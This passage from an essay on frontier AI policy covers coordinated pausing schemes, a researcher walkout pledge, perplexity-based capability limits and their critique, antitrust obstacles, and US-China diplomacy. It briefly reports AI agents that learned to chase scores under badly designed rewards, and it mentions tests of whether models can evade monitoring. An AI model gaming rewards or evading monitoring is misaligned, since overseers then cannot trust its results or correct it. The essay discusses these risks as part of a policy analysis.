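OpenAI's early evidence in August about Astra's skill at cyberattacks is the sort of result that could trigger such a pause. Under the scheme, OpenAI would have warned its rivals at once instead of announcing its pause afterwards.

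The paper leaves open how badly a model must fail and which other models count as similar. The definition of "similar" matters a good deal when one developer leads and others follow, because the leader's model will usually fail first. If a follower's weaker model doesn't count as similar, the follower can keep training until it catches up, but if it does count, the follower has to stop because of a danger its models may not yet pose. The scheme would also require developers to keep the weights of their frontier models private, since nobody can restrict access to a file that people have already downloaded. Moonshot, which now competes by releasing its weights, would have to stop doing so for its frontier models.

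A company that expects a failed test to halt its work has a reason to test less rigorously, or late. The paper suggests protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders the power to see documents and interview staff. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. "Sufficiently" is vague, however, and the same experts might agree much less about any particular test.

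Developers could write most of the missing definitions themselves at the regular meetings under the White House accord, within the legal limits described below.

### A pledge by researchers

Employees might publish exact terms if their companies won't. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that takes effect only when a set number of people at every frontier lab have signed it. Signatories would then stop working on capabilities for an agreed number of months, whether by taking leave, walking out or doing only safety research. Until the pledge took effect, a website would keep the names secret but publish a running total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". Signatories could see how close the pledge was to taking effect, and none of them would have to stop work alone.

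The pledge needs enough signatures from every lab on its list (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek), so the least willing lab's staff can block it. xAI was missing even from the July letter, which asked for far less, and Moonshot isn't on the pledge's list. A condition that named only three or four labs would be easier to meet, and a short walkout at those labs would still slow frontier development.

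The author leaves the idea for someone else to run and acknowledges practical difficulties. Organisers would have to confirm that each signatory works at a frontier lab without alerting the employer, and the author knows of no way to do this without some risk. People who walk out could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse. Delay also weakens the pledge, because AI is doing a growing share of the research that a walkout would interrupt. The author agreed with a commenter that researchers' chance to have a major effect may be ending.

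Employers could remove the largest of these risks by promising not to dismiss anyone who signs and to give them unpaid leave. A company that says its rivals are all that prevent it from pausing would lose little by making this promise, since its staff would stop work only when its rivals' staff did too.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit should depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what their models do, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested using perplexity and other evaluations to measure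 how close a model is to a limit.

A language model works through text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity summarises how good these predictions are on text that was not in the training data. For each token that did come next, take the probability p that the model had given it. Then average the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

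log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the actual tokens. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77, so the perplexity is about 2.15. The model did as well as if it had chosen each time among slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

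Pachocki, who argued for the measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, published the company's own scores. The middle column below shows them converted, assuming they use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI found or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
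| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

Nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki doesn't know which will appear at the score in the last row. He wants developers to commit to stopping at an agreed score until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading the model's written reasoning.

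Perplexity has one clear advantage over the usual proposal, a cap on computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently, which a cap on the amount would miss. Anthropic has since provided some evidence for this. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

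Comparing scores between companies is harder. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 760 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 800, the models score 0.76 and 0.95. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem. Scores also depend on the text used. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify the figures, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. An embedded evaluator could keep a secret set of texts and run every developer's models on it.

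Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, raised a deeper objection on 4 December, that a developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
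| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. The index also rose from 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the pretraining score hardly moved. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have prevented very little of OpenAI's progress in that time.

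Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Once developers have to stay above a certain score, they will look for ways to make models more capable without lowering it. A company could omit the kind of text used in the test from pretraining and add it later. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

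Kaplan would rather combine several checks: tests of what finished models can do, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. He and OpenAI disagree less than it sounds, because Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI never proposed using it alone. Kaplan's objections are strong against perplexity as the only limit, but much weaker against perplexity as one of several.

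The exchange itself is mildly encouraging. OpenAI published figures that it considered commercially sensitive, and within two weeks Anthropic had published its own.

An agreed limit might also ease the uncertainty that ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, because developers would know exactly where the limit was, even if they didn't know where the danger began. But passing a limit of 0.70 wouldn't hurt the company that did it, so the agreement would need to attach some consequence, perhaps that everyone else would then be free to resume.

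OpenAI's proposal includes no consequences for noncompliance. Diario TI notes that it doesn't say who would verify compliance, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no first limit or date. OpenAI could propose the first limit itself by naming the score at which it would stop if certain rivals agreed to stop there too.

### Whether the law allows it

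American competition law is a more serious obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they might condemn a pause outright as a restriction of output, without weighing its benefits, because competing companies would be agreeing to produce less AI or produce it later.

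A safety motive may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A judge might see catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company's lawyers can't count on it. State governments and private parties can sue even if the federal government chooses not to, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

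Existing antitrust exemptions cover only part of what developers need. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harms, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the venture notifies the government. That helps companies that want to design safety tests together. But the act, which the American law firm Holland & Knight describes as a partial shelter, generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a pause would. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims if they take part in a voluntary agreement for national defence, but only the government can sponsor such an agreement.

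*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of its scheme, and Felstead has assessed the legal risk of each.

| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Agreement | They have promised one another to pause in set circumstances | High |
| Shared auditor | Each has a separate contract with an auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | More defensible, but real |
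| Law | A statute requires it | Largely disappears |

Unfortunately, the features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the companies made an agreement.

Holland & Knight thinks the form of an agreement matters a great deal. A court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second is legally safer largely because it doesn't include a pause. It could still help if auditors also published what each company was doing, because each developer could then decide for itself whether to keep holding back. American courts generally don't treat companies that merely react to each other's public conduct as having made an agreement.

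Even a public offer carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. A developer that published exact terms for a pause and named its rivals would be doing something similar, though for a much better reason. It could first ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, but private parties could still sue.

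The two federal agencies are considering new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead (2025) reports in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that several submissions have asked them to protect joint safety work, and that Anthropic asked for guidance on this in 2024. Companies can also lobby together for a law that would make them all pause, since antitrust law protects joint appeals to the government.

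Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, opposes Amodei's idea of a waiver from these rules because it would let a few powerful companies in one country decide how fast everyone may develop AI. His worry is reasonable, and it is an argument for limiting the waiver to pauses in large training runs and opening it to any developer that accepts inspection.

Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* gives the context of Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. He was talking about assuring the public that AI companies will act responsibly, and his examples were independent auditors and safety cases. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Each company can do these things alone, so he did not claim that rivals could safely sign a pact to pause.

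Competition law does not excuse a developer for lacking an auditor, training records or a published plan for stopping. It is a better excuse for not signing an agreement with rivals, if the developer has asked the government what it would allow.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government could solve the legal problem and provide enforcement, but President Trump wants neither a slowdown nor much regulation. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms he offered the companies at the White House that month: press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Trump called the resulting accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. So even the three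 leading American developers lack the common power that Hobbes thought would make it safe to go first.

But developers can still slow down if a president declines to order it, and a company told to police itself can do so strictly. Congress may also be more receptive than the president. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A developer can't make Congress pass a law, but it can support one that would bind both it and its rivals, as Amodei now does for pacing.

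China's government has not welcomed the American calls to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports the same suspicion and says Amodei has acknowledged a tension between slowing frontier AI development and keeping the American lead.

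The New Indian Express column applies Roussel and colleagues' model to this tension. In the model, a state that is behind becomes willing to pause once it sees a catastrophe as bad enough, so evidence of danger should do more than a shortage of chips to persuade China to pause. By the column's count, Amodei's September essay had three paragraphs on restricting chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. Chip controls protect the American lead, but they make it harder to persuade China that a pause is sincere.

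The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that the presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither side can learn from an accident hotline whether the other has stopped training. Over time, though, it might give both governments a more realistic idea of the danger.

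Whether an American pause is worthwhile without China depends mostly on how long it lasts. If ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead is right, American companies could stop for three months and still be ahead when they resumed. During that time, the most capable models would not improve, and researchers could study them. During a two-year pause, Chinese developers would probably overtake the American companies. China's absence therefore justifies keeping an American pause short or provisional, but it is a poor reason to refuse to try one.

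Amodei proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argues that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose relatively little strategic advantage, and that the change might make everyone much safer. Such a limit would be harder to verify than a stop, because an inspector would have to measure the rate of progress rather than just confirm that no training run had happened.

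American developers can't negotiate for their government, but they can publish safety tests that Chinese companies are able to repeat, and state terms that a Chinese company could accept. The finished models of Moonshot and others that release their weights are easier to check than those of their American rivals, because anyone can download them and measure what they can do. But what these companies are training now is as hidden from outsiders as it is at any other developer. American developers would need inspectors in Chinese data centres to find out, and they could hardly expect Moonshot to admit inspectors unless they offered the same access to their own data centres.
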